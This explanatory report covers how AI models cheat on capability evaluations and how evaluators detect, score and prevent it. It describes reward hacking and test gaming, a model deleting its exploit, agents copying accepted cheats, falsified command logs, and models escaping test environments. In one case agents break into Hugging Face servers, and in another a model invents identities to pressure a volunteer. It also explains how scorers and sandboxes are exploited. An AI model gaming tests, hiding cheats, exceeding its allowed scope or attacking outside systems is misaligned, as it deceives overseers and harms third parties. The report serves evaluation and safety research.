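which gives (0.872 − 0.829) / (1 − 0.829) ≈ 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. All the disagreements went the same way, with one person consistently harsher. Their AI judges matched the people on every case where the people agreed on a more detailed label, which is encouraging but leaves out the cases that were hardest to call.

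A model could also hide its cheating. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic report of a model that deleted its exploit after running it. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and as far as AISI knows, no undetected cheating has inflated them. AISI cautions that its methods may become less effective as models improve.

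### Loopholes that models have not used yet

Reading transcripts reveals a loophole only after a model has tried it. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to look for loopholes before a test begins. It directs an AI coding agent to study how a benchmark works, check it for eight types of flaw, and build an attack that earns the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The attack may use only the information and actions available to a model taking the test.

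Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. It found 219 flaws, and its attacks scored close to 100% on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. The most damaging flaws were basic. Some scorers ran in the same environment as the model, where the model could interfere with them, and others trusted files that the model could have written. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in the benchmark.

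BenchJack shows how a benchmark can be exploited, which may be very different from what models do when they take it. CAISI found unintended solutions in about 0.3% of its logs on SWE-bench Verified, while BenchJack could pass almost all of the benchmark's problems with such solutions. Unlike the models in CAISI's logs, BenchJack had instructions to look for loopholes. But a coding agent found these flaws with little human help, so a capable model could also find them during a test.

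### Agents that copy each other

Developers increasingly test and use models in teams, where one agent can read another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied what happens when one agent cheats, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions told agents to say so if a task was impossible, and not to tamper with the tests or write code just to pass them.

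Agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which Vaid used for most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the team's shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of 84 such cases and reported the faulty test every time.

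Vaid's main explanation is that agents take acceptance as permission, and one result supports this particularly well. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, although they had not seen another agent's cheat. In a comparison group that was not told this, only 4 of 68 cheated. Evaluators often explain their grading to a model, and Vaid's result suggests that an innocent description of the grader can increase cheating.

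Permission can't be the only reason agents copy a cheat, because many copied cheats that had been rejected. The cheat also shows them a method that works. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents where nothing was labelled as accepted, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A warning from an honest agent helped a great deal before the cheat had been accepted, but much less afterwards.

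Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, so the rates may not carry over to other work. The experiments still cast doubt on treating repeated passes as separate pieces of evidence. Ten independent passes are much better evidence than one, but if the agents share a record, one may have found a loophole and the other nine may have copied it. Starting again with a clean session seems to help. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not, but the gap nearly vanished when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

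### Closing the loopholes

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends reviewing transcripts whenever evaluators test a new model, not only when they adopt a new test. It also recommends clear rules and tighter control over what models can access. CAISI now runs its coding tests entirely offline, but it lets models install software and visit approved sites in its cybersecurity tests.

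A threshold test that cuts off the internet may underestimate the danger, because a real attacker can look things up. CAISI saw models make legitimate use of documentation and of a public database of factored numbers. Evaluators should probably allow general reference material, which would help with a real target, and block write-ups of the test itself, which would not. They have to decide where to draw that line for each test.

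CAISI's old rules for CVE-Bench barred models from looking up any additional information about the flaw, which was too strict because a human researcher would normally download and inspect the software. The rules were also too loose, because they did not explicitly require the model to use the flaw. The new rules allow the download and count taking the server down by other means as a failure. The clearer rules also reduced the AI reviewers' false alarms. There is a separate dispute over whether to fail, discard or count a run that uses an unintended solution, and it badly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

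Solution contamination and grader gaming need separate defences. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested scripted attacks of both kinds on machine-learning tasks. Protecting the scorer stopped every attempt to tamper with it but left the hidden test data readable, while blocking access to the data stopped the reading but left the scorer open to tampering. Only using both defences stopped both attacks. The experiments used small models and known attacks, so they do not show that the combination would hold against a stronger model that could devise its own attacks.

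Patching the loophole a model used is often not enough. After Wang and colleagues patched their benchmarks, the original attacks almost stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones. The share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, three rounds of patching brought it below 10%, and to zero on two. Some other benchmarks needed a redesign because the scorer and the model shared an environment. Wang and colleagues' checklist for designers therefore starts with running the scorer somewhere the model cannot reach. It also includes an easy test of the scorer: submitting empty answers to every task to see whether any earn marks.

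Luo and colleagues recommend running the models again after each repair. In one SWE-bench Pro task, a repair blocked the project history but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere. The old exploit failed when replayed, so the repair appeared to work, but one of seven fresh attempts found the copy. In a robot-modelling task, three models had passed by downloading an existing description of the robot. The researchers then cut off outside access and gave each model three more attempts. Fable 5 passed once by doing the work, and the other eight attempts failed.

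## How to score a run that took an unintended route

When evaluators find that a model cheated to pass a run, they can count the run as a failure, count it as a success, or leave it out. The choice hardly matters if only a few runs are affected, but in June 2026 it made a very large difference to METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model.

### Three results for one model

METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its usual software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

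| How METR treated the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the standard method puts GPT-5.6 Sol below Claude Mythos and roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. The highest of the three figures is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, far longer than any task in METR's set. METR considers none of them a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

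### What each rule assumes

Suppose that a share c of a model's runs on a task cheated, and that the honest runs succeeded at a rate r. Let q be the chance that the cheating runs would have succeeded if the model had done the work properly. The success rate that evaluators want to know is

(1 − c)r + cq

Evaluators can use the transcripts to estimate how often the model cheated (c) and how often it succeeded in the other runs (r). They cannot observe how often it would have solved the task properly in the runs where it cheated (q), so each scoring rule is in effect a guess at q. Counting the cheating runs as failures sets q to 0, which assumes the model could not have solved the task properly in those runs. Counting them as successes sets q to 1, unless the evaluators think taking the unintended route is itself the ability they are testing for, in which case they don't need q. Leaving the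 runs out sets q equal to r, which assumes the cheating runs resemble the rest.

In an invented example, a model attempts a task ten times, with four honest passes, two honest failures and four successful cheats. Its success rate is 40% if the cheats count as failures, 80% if they count as successes, and 67% if the evaluators leave them out.

The first assumption is reasonable if the model cheats because it is stuck, and there is some evidence for this. On SWE-bench Pro, Luo and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer problems than Fable 5. Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13, while Fable 5.1 mostly did not cheat and failed. But a model may also cheat just because it is quicker. In another SWE-bench Pro task, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the official fix from the project's history, then solved the problem honestly when the researchers removed the history.

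METR's standard rule, which counts cheating runs as failures, makes sense for people who want to use the model. A company that asks for working software and gets code that fools the tests has received nothing useful. The rule is less suitable for a threshold test, because a model that often cheats will score lower than an equally able model that does not, although it is no less dangerous. If a developer is trying to rule out a dangerous ability, counting the cheats as successes is more cautious. Google's evaluators did this with two of Gemini 3 Pro's hacking challenges, but experts had told them that the model could probably have solved both properly. Counting every cheating run by GPT-5.6 Sol as a success gives a time horizon too long for METR's tasks to measure.

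### Why leaving the runs out failed

Leaving out the suspect runs works only if enough other runs remain to estimate r for each task. METR normally runs each task six times. If the model cheats in all six runs, the task drops out of the estimate.

METR had few long tasks to begin with, and it lost all its data on several informative ones this way. The short tasks that remain are little help, because a model with a 20-hour horizon and one with a 2,000-hour horizon would both pass nearly all of them. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work.

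Even with more data, the 71-hour estimate could be biased. If the model cheated mainly when it was stuck, the remaining runs are the ones that were going well, and the estimate is too high. If it cheated wherever a loophole was easy to find, the bias could go either way. We cannot tell from METR's three numbers which of these happened.

### How METR still reached a conclusion

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research or that the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based these conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

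The trend is weaker evidence than the benchmark scores, because it is a poor guide to any one model, while the scores concern this model. The model may have cheated on those tests too, but undetected cheating would mostly have raised its scores, so unremarkable scores are still somewhat reassuring. METR also did not need a precise horizon. Even 40 hours, the top of the interval under its standard rule, is about one working week, which is probably well short of what replacing a research team would require.

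Readers have to take some of this on trust, because OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before it came out. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was only about confidential information, and that it did not change any conclusions because of the review. But it acknowledges that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

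METR also believes that scaffold prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Another evaluator could therefore run the same model on the same tasks with slightly different instructions and find a much smaller or larger gap between the three results.

### When the choice of rule matters less

The reported gap was much smaller for GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model that METR added to its chart in April 2026. Its horizon was reportedly about 5.7 hours when cheating runs counted as failures and about 13 hours when they counted as successes, a little over twice as long. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the second figure is at least 24 times the first. The only available source for both GPT-5.4 figures is Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news report that relays them from an unnamed observer.

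Smith notes that 13 hours would put GPT-5.4 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of about 12 hours, but the two figures are scored differently. The 13-hour figure counts cheating runs as successes, while METR's standard method counts them as failures. Opus 4.6's figure might also rise if its cheating runs counted as successes. The report also goes too far in claiming that the higher score shows a benchmark failure and not a capability gain, because GPT-5.4 might have solved some of the tasks even if it hadn't cheated.

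The scoring choice made almost no difference on *OWE-Bench*, the engineering benchmark. *OWE-Bench* gave an attempt zero if the model intentionally cheated and the exploit reached the graded work. This changed the scores of only eight of 2,912 attempts, and keeping the original scores would not have changed any model's rank. *OWE-Bench* includes the original scores for those eight attempts, so readers can check.

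A zero on OWE-Bench means the model did no better than the starting solution it was given. In PostTrainBench, a model has to improve another model through further training. If the AI judge flags a run for cheating, the run similarly gets the score of the untrained starting model. Both benchmarks score a cheating run as if the model had done no useful work. This adapts METR's standard rule to tasks that don't have a simple pass or fail.

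### Running the task again

A more direct approach is to close the loophole and run the task again, which replaces the guess at q with a measurement. Anthropic did this for some results on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require a model to search the web. In March 2026, an improved detection system found 11 questions that Claude Opus 4.6 had answered by an unintended route while working as a team of agents. Anthropic updated its list of blocked sources and reran them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, eight of the answers were still correct, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

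The same check on Claude Sonnet 4.6 also flagged 11 questions. Only five answers were still correct, and Anthropic lowered the model's score from 82.62% to 82.07% in its *System Card* (2026). This drop corresponds to seven questions rather than the expected six, and Anthropic does not explain the difference. The measured values of q are about 73% for Opus and 45% for Sonnet. Eleven questions are too few to show that the two models really differ, but both values are well away from 0% and 100%.

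When each model worked as a single agent, Anthropic marked answers to flagged questions wrong instead of rerunning the questions. Marking three of Opus 4.6's answers wrong lowered its score from 83.97% to 83.73%, and marking nine of Sonnet 4.6's wrong lowered its score from 74.72% to 74.01%. If Sonnet had kept about the same share of correct answers as in the other rerun, it would have lost roughly 0.4 points instead of 0.7. That difference is small enough that Anthropic's shortcut is easy to defend.

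Reruns matter more when a model has cheated on much of a test. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, reran two whole benchmarks. An AI auditor judged that Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, had looked up the known fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. Cursor then removed the projects' histories and blocked internet access, except to sites for installing software packages. The model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

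If Cursor had instead counted every looked-up fix as a failure, the score would have been about 32%. The rerun implies the model could solve about three-quarters of the problems whose fixes it had looked up, assuming its other results stayed the same. The table compares the reruns with what each scoring rule would have given. The figures for leaving runs out and for counting them as failures are calculated from the published numbers, and they adjust only for the successful runs that reviewers flagged.

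| Model and test | As successes | Left out | As failures | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 71% | 32% | 73.0% |
| Opus 4.6, BrowseComp | 86.8% | 86.7% | 85.9% | 86.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6, BrowseComp | 82.6% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 82.1% |

Leaving the runs out came closest to the rerun in the first two cases, but it gave METR an almost useless interval. The benchmarks in those two cases have hundreds of equally weighted questions, so evaluators can drop many of them and still have a good estimate, whereas METR's horizon depended on a handful of long tasks.

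The effect of closing the loopholes varied greatly between models. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, while Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in the study. An evaluator therefore can't apply a correction derived from one model to another. Jain adds that the size of the drop depends on the prompts, and that models tried to cheat more often when told to work without stopping.

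### The limits and costs of a rerun

Passing again with the loophole closed is good evidence that a model has the ability, provided someone checks the new transcript for a different loophole. A failure is harder to interpret, partly because a few attempts may not be enough. In the robot-modelling task that Luo and colleagues repaired, one model failed all three attempts, but its best score was 0.97 out of 1. It had correctly described all 12 of the robot's rigid parts and got a detail of one joint wrong. A strict pass mark gives this the same result as an attempt by a model with no idea how to do the task.

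The repair may also remove legitimate help. Jain points out that some tests are meant to measure how well a model uses a real project's history and other context, and in those tests broad access is part of the task. Opus 4.8's score of 73.0% may therefore be slightly too low if the repair blocked some legitimate uses of the internet along with the leaked fixes.

In the worst case, the repair makes the task impossible. Luo and colleagues guard against this by checking that a known correct solution still gets full marks. If no model then passes honestly, they report that the loophole is closed but do not approve the task for further use. The repair also has to change something that affects the run. In one SWE-bench Pro task, the identifier of the official fix appeared in a settings field that the testing software never used, so deleting it there would not have affected the run.

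Evaluators cannot completely close some loopholes. Anthropic can block the pages known to contain BrowseComp answers, but it cannot cut off the web because BrowseComp tests web searching. Outside evaluators may also lose access to an unreleased model before they finish repairing the tasks.

Staff time is usually a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing. GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model on *OWE-Bench*, cost about $235 per attempt, so repeating eight attempts would cost less than $2,000. METR says that an evaluation already takes at least one to two weeks, during which several people check the runs flagged for cheating. METR did not report rerunning GPT-5.6 Sol's suspect tasks, which would have required staff to find and close the loopholes in each one, run the model again and review the new transcripts.

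Repairing a task also makes new scores hard to compare with old ones, especially on a chart that tracks models over several years. CAISI faced this problem when a new version of CVE-Bench, the set of hacking tasks based on known software flaws, closed several loopholes. CAISI planned to adopt the changes, but a fair comparison would require rerunning the older models. AISI warns that as developers release models faster, outside evaluators may not have time for the checks that a high-confidence result needs.

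Evaluators can avoid some of this work by closing known loopholes before they run the test. The AI company Poolside did this for its Laguna models. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that all four agent benchmarks Poolside used were vulnerable to some degree, through leaked project histories or web searches for the solutions. Poolside removed the leaked histories, sent its fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers, and took every reported score from runs on the repaired tasks. Models could still search the web, so Poolside also had an AI judge and human reviewers check the runs. They found no significant cheating.

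## When the unintended route is itself the dangerous ability

Closing a loophole and rerunning a task shows whether a model can do the task as intended, but not how dangerous the discarded run was. In most tests this hardly matters, because the loophole takes no dangerous skill to use, as when a model copies a published fix. In a cybersecurity test, though, a model may get around the task by breaking into a computer it was not supposed to touch, which is the kind of ability the test is meant to detect. That run doesn't measure the intended task, but it may still be evidence about whether the model has reached a capability threshold. The strength of that evidence depends on what the route required and whether an attacker could use it outside the test.

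### A badly configured test system

OpenAI (2024) reported an early case in its September system card for o1. A version of o1-preview without its safety measures was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it was supposed to find and exploit a flaw in software on another machine. A bug had stopped that machine from starting. While looking for the machine, the model found that a configuration mistake had left the host computer's controls open. It briefly tried to repair the target machine, then used the controls to start a new copy of it that printed the flag.

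This took an ordinary administrator's skills and no new attack. OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expected. It also saw elements of power-seeking, since the model had responded to an impossible goal by gaining access to more resources. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) calls the episode a clear instance of reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) and says the model had essentially escaped its test environment. OpenAI would reply that its security never depended on the barrier the model crossed.

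Other results from the same tests suggest that the model was a weak hacker. Scott Alexander noted on Astral Codex Ten that it could pass some high-school-level hacking challenges but no college-level ones. The captured flag was therefore poor evidence of hacking skill. OpenAI (2024) wrote in its December system card that it had not seen the finished o1 do anything similar in its cybersecurity tests.

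### An unsolvable test

In a more worrying case, AISI accidentally configured one of its hacking tests so that no solution existed. The model, which AISI does not name, wrote and ran code on an outside service on the open internet and used it to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked nothing, but AISI says it could have succeeded if the systems had not been built securely.

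Attacking a defended organisation from outside is harder than using controls that someone has left open. But the model's attempt failed, so it is better evidence of persistence than of skill. AISI strengthened its security afterwards. It also concluded that cheating could do more damage as models improve, even if they don't cheat more often.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company while being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark that Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built from 898 real flaws in widely used software. Each task gives the model a known flaw and an input that triggers it. The model has to turn the flaw into an attack that runs code the attacker should not be able to run.

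OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards on the benchmark to measure the most its models could do. It meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but they could install software through a shared service. OpenAI's technical report describes how agents used a previously unknown flaw in this service to reach the internet. They then found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had exposed publicly. Using these credentials and other previously unknown flaws, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July and gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

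OpenAI (2026) first said that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found a different main motive. About 1,200 agents had been leaving each other messages in the shared service, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. According to the report, the agents had worked out within four hours how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task.

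But the agents had also read the ExploitGym paper, which says that a judge checks whether the model used the intended flaw. So they expected to fail if they only submitted the flag, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never run that check, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score". The attack took a great deal of hacking skill but could not have raised the score, because a trick that needed little skill would already have earned full marks.

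The break-in probably took more skill than the benchmark. An ExploitGym task supplies the flaw and the program's source code. At Hugging Face, the agents had to find flaws in live systems, which OpenAI says they did without the source code, and then move from one machine to the next. OpenAI concluded that the abilities its models had shown in simulated networks "do apply in real-world settings". Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, also takes the incident as proof that the best models can both find and exploit new flaws. Some readers suspected a marketing stunt, and he replies that Hugging Face would have had to take part in it.

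OpenAI goes further in its technical report and says that agents can successfully attack "hardened production environments". This claim is harder to assess because METR's investigation did not cover the extent of the breach, and the agents got part of the way in with credentials that anybody could have found.

The break-in was also the work of a large group of agents running for days. METR believes that the group reached several milestones in its wider cheating effort that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. By contrast, the main results in the ExploitGym paper come from one attempt per task with a two-hour limit. The break-in does not by itself meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, because that threshold concerns many well-defended critical systems, but it is stronger evidence about that threshold than a high ExploitGym score would have been.

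### Routes that also exist outside the test

Real attackers take the easiest route they can find, and a simple trick that works on a real target does as much damage as a sophisticated one. On this argument, evaluators should not discount a success for being easy if the same route exists outside the test.

ExploitGym gives the argument some support. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the intended flaw for only 120 of them. Wang, Schiller and colleagues call successes through other flaws "an important capability signal in its own right". Usually the model had come across a more powerful flaw near the one it was given. Less often, it abandoned the given flaw as unusable and searched the program for a new one, as a determined attacker would.

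The researchers still leave these successes out of their main score. Real software often has several flaws, some easier to exploit than the intended one, and a model may already know about flaws in old versions. Models are also easier to compare when they all have to exploit the same flaw. These are good reasons to exclude the successes from a benchmark score, but the attacks could still do harm.

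The main objection to the easiest-route argument is that exploiting a flaw peculiar to a test environment is weak evidence of ability against defended targets. ExploitGym also provides evidence for this objection. The researchers switched off standard defences for their main runs, then switched them on and retested each model on the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Flags captured by any flaw | Successes through the intended flaw | Successes with defences on |
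|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |

The last column sums the published results for three kinds of software. Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes and GPT-5.4 kept 6%, so a success against an undefended target can badly overstate the threat to a defended one, especially for the weaker model.

The two sides mostly disagree about whether the weakness would exist on a real target. The answer can differ from one step of an attack to the next. In the July incident, the method for generating flags worked only on the benchmark, and OpenAI itself had arranged for agents to share a login to the software service. But the service was a commercial product, and OpenAI worked with its developer to reproduce the flaws and check the patches. The flaws at Hugging Face were in systems its customers were using. Evaluators could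 therefore dismiss the flag trick as an artefact of the test and still take the break-in seriously.

A route that also exists outside the test may still add little danger if people can already use it without a model's help. The CSIS primer argues that evaluators should ask what additional risk a model creates compared with the tools an attacker already has. By that standard, finding an exposed password is a small addition for a skilled criminal, though finding passwords much faster or at a much larger scale might not be. A pass by an easy route can therefore be given less weight, but only if the route was already easy for the attacker.

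### The test system as a target

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can use the ability a security test measures, finding and exploiting weaknesses, to attack the computer that runs the test or the program that grades it. The paper describes cheating and competence in this field as "expressions of the same underlying capability". If the target is carefully checked cryptographic software and the test runs on an ordinary computer, breaking the test may be easier than solving it. The test environment therefore has to be more secure than the target.

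Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest sending an agent to attack the environment, as BenchJack does, but with a set budget, such as $10,000. If the attack fails within that budget and models can solve the tasks for less, a pass is more likely to reflect the intended skill. They present this only as a rough guide. It could mislead in a case like the July incident, because a budget for a single agent would not account for hundreds of agents that pool their work.

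They also suggest hiding random values in places an honest solver has no reason to look. A model that repeats one of these values has accessed something it should not have, and evaluators should not trust its score. For a threshold test, though, evaluators would also need to know how the model gained access.

Agents can also falsify the records of a test. METR found at least 96 transcripts, out of about 1,300, in which agents had falsified the recorded output of a command. All the cases it found were small, obvious trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. If a model could do this well, evaluators who rely on transcripts would struggle to tell which route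 it had taken.

### Flawed tests or rogue models

Some commentators blame the tests. In *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, O'Brien (2026) argues that the recent breakouts reveal flawed evaluation, not rogue models. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach counts about 17,600 recovered agent actions in the July incident but denies that they amount to a rogue AI. Dubach also separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. Alexander had made much the same point about o1-preview, describing it as a hacking AI that nobody had told not to hack its evaluators.

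The tests were flawed. In two of the three episodes, the intended target was missing or the task had no solution, and many ExploitGym tasks were impossible too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's developers that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved through the intended flaw. OpenAI's figure is lower, perhaps because its grader accepted flags that models had reached in other ways.

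OpenAI also ran the test without the protections it gives customers. When it later added its standard product software and instructions, the models' tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

Bad tests are only part of the explanation. The agents had instructions to use only the given flaw. According to METR, agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined it anyway, while OpenAI quotes a few that refused. OpenAI also found that probing of off-limits infrastructure increased during one of the training runs behind the research model, because the training sometimes rewarded it.

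AISI had a separate incident that month, in a test that deliberately gave agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 of 122 runs in which agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. A faulty prompt had led some agents to conclude that they could not solve the task within its limits, but others took unauthorised action despite having the instructions they needed.

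Whether the models were "rogue" matters a great deal for how far to trust them. It matters much less for a misuse threshold because, as CSIS points out, a model can be dangerous while doing exactly what a malicious user wants. An impossible task may explain why the agents looked for another way in, but not how they were able to break into Hugging Face. The hundredfold drop in OpenAI's later experiment measures how often models attack under standard instructions, and an attacker would give them different ones.

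## How prompts, tools and computing budget change a score

Evaluators can raise an existing model's score by improving its instructions or scaffold, allowing it more attempts or a larger computing budget, or training it briefly on the task. Better elicitation of this kind may therefore be the only reason a model passes a test it used to fail. Such a pass is still evidence of danger, since an attacker could make the same improvements, but it is poor evidence that the newest model is more capable than older ones. How much each improvement raises the score depends heavily on the task and on how good the original setup was.

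### Prompts and scaffolds

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 capture-the-flag challenges at high-school level. An early agent running GPT-4 solved 40% of them, and another running Gemini 1.0 solved 29%. A later agent with specially built interactive tools reached 72%. In December 2024, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* that their much simpler agent had solved 95%.

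The earlier agents used different models and attempted slightly different subsets of the challenges, so the jump from 29% to 95% overstates the effect of the new design. Palisade also ran the benchmark's original agent design, which allows a fairer comparison. With GPT-4o, the original design solved 26 of 85 challenges in one attempt and 43 in the best of ten. Palisade's design solved 79 in the best of five using only GPT-4o, and 81 when a stronger model, o1-preview, wrote the plans.

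The improvements were ordinary changes to how the agent worked. It wrote out its reasoning before each action, made a plan partway through, and had 30 turns instead of 10. It could see its whole history instead of the last five steps, and common hacking tools were already installed on the machine. The researchers also tested the agent with features removed one at a time. It solved 8 fewer challenges when the model no longer had to write its commands in a fixed format, which was the largest drop. It solved 4 fewer with only 10 turns, and 3 fewer when they removed either the planning step or the extra tools. They considered the written reasoning their most important improvement, but they did not test the final agent without it.

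Turtayev and colleagues also suspected that OpenAI's models had seen part of the benchmark in training, because an agent running an older model sometimes submitted flags from unrelated challenges. But GPT-4o had the same training under both designs, so memorization is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 43 to 79.

More recent comparisons have found much smaller differences between scaffolds, probably because the ordinary ones are now good. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's own simple scaffolds with the programming tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. METR resampled its results many times. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's tool beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, OpenAI's tool won in only 14.5%. Both tools are built mainly for working alongside a person, and GPT-5 often finished by offering more help even though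 there was no user.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by at most eight percentage points, but changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. The choice of scaffold could therefore affect the score much more when the evaluator sets a tight token limit than when tokens are plentiful.

### More attempts

A model that solves a challenge in 5% of attempts has about a 79% chance of solving it at least once in 30 attempts, if the attempts are independent. Anthropic used 30 attempts per challenge when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 for hacking skills.

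The real gain from repeated attempts is usually smaller because a model tends to fail the same tasks every time. In Palisade's tests of the original design, GPT-4 solved 47% of the challenges in one attempt and 62% in the best of ten. With a 47% chance on every challenge, it would have solved nearly all of them within ten attempts.

Extra attempts also use computing power that the evaluator could have spent on one longer attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study by AISI researchers, compared several short attempts with one long attempt using the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, splitting the budget over ten short attempts raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the score rose only from 67% to 70%. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems,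 when the researchers split the budget, because each attempt had less time to make progress.

The same researchers let models submit repeated answers within a single attempt. This raised scores on all five benchmarks they tried, by 6 to 17 points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 9 points when the model received no feedback and 25 points when the evaluators told it whether each answer was right.

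Scoring a model on the best of many attempts suits hacking, because an attacker can usually see which attempt worked. It suits expert judgement less well, because someone who gets 30 different answers may have no way to pick the right one. Anthropic makes the related point that success on its network attack challenges after many attempts could help an expert, but may not help a novice who needs the model to work alone.

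In Palisade's tests, GPT-4o solved about three times as many challenges when it was given step-by-step reasoning, repeated attempts and a better scaffold. Evaluators who leave out the first two can miss much of what a model can do. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its early tests had left them out.

### Larger token budgets

The clearest recent evidence that a test can miss a model's ability comes from letting models work for longer on cybersecurity tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 by AISI and the security company Irregular, describes tests with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. An attempt with the higher limit cost about $10 on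 average and never more than $60, so an attacker could easily afford it. AISI warns that a model scoring 5% with 2 million tokens might score 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a capability threshold.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the same effect in terms of the 80% time horizon. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Progress also looks faster at the larger budget, where the trend in horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper.

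Long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit affects them first. AISI estimates that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. A tight limit barely lowers a weak model's score, because the model would fail the long tasks anyway, but a strong model may fail them only because it ran out of tokens.

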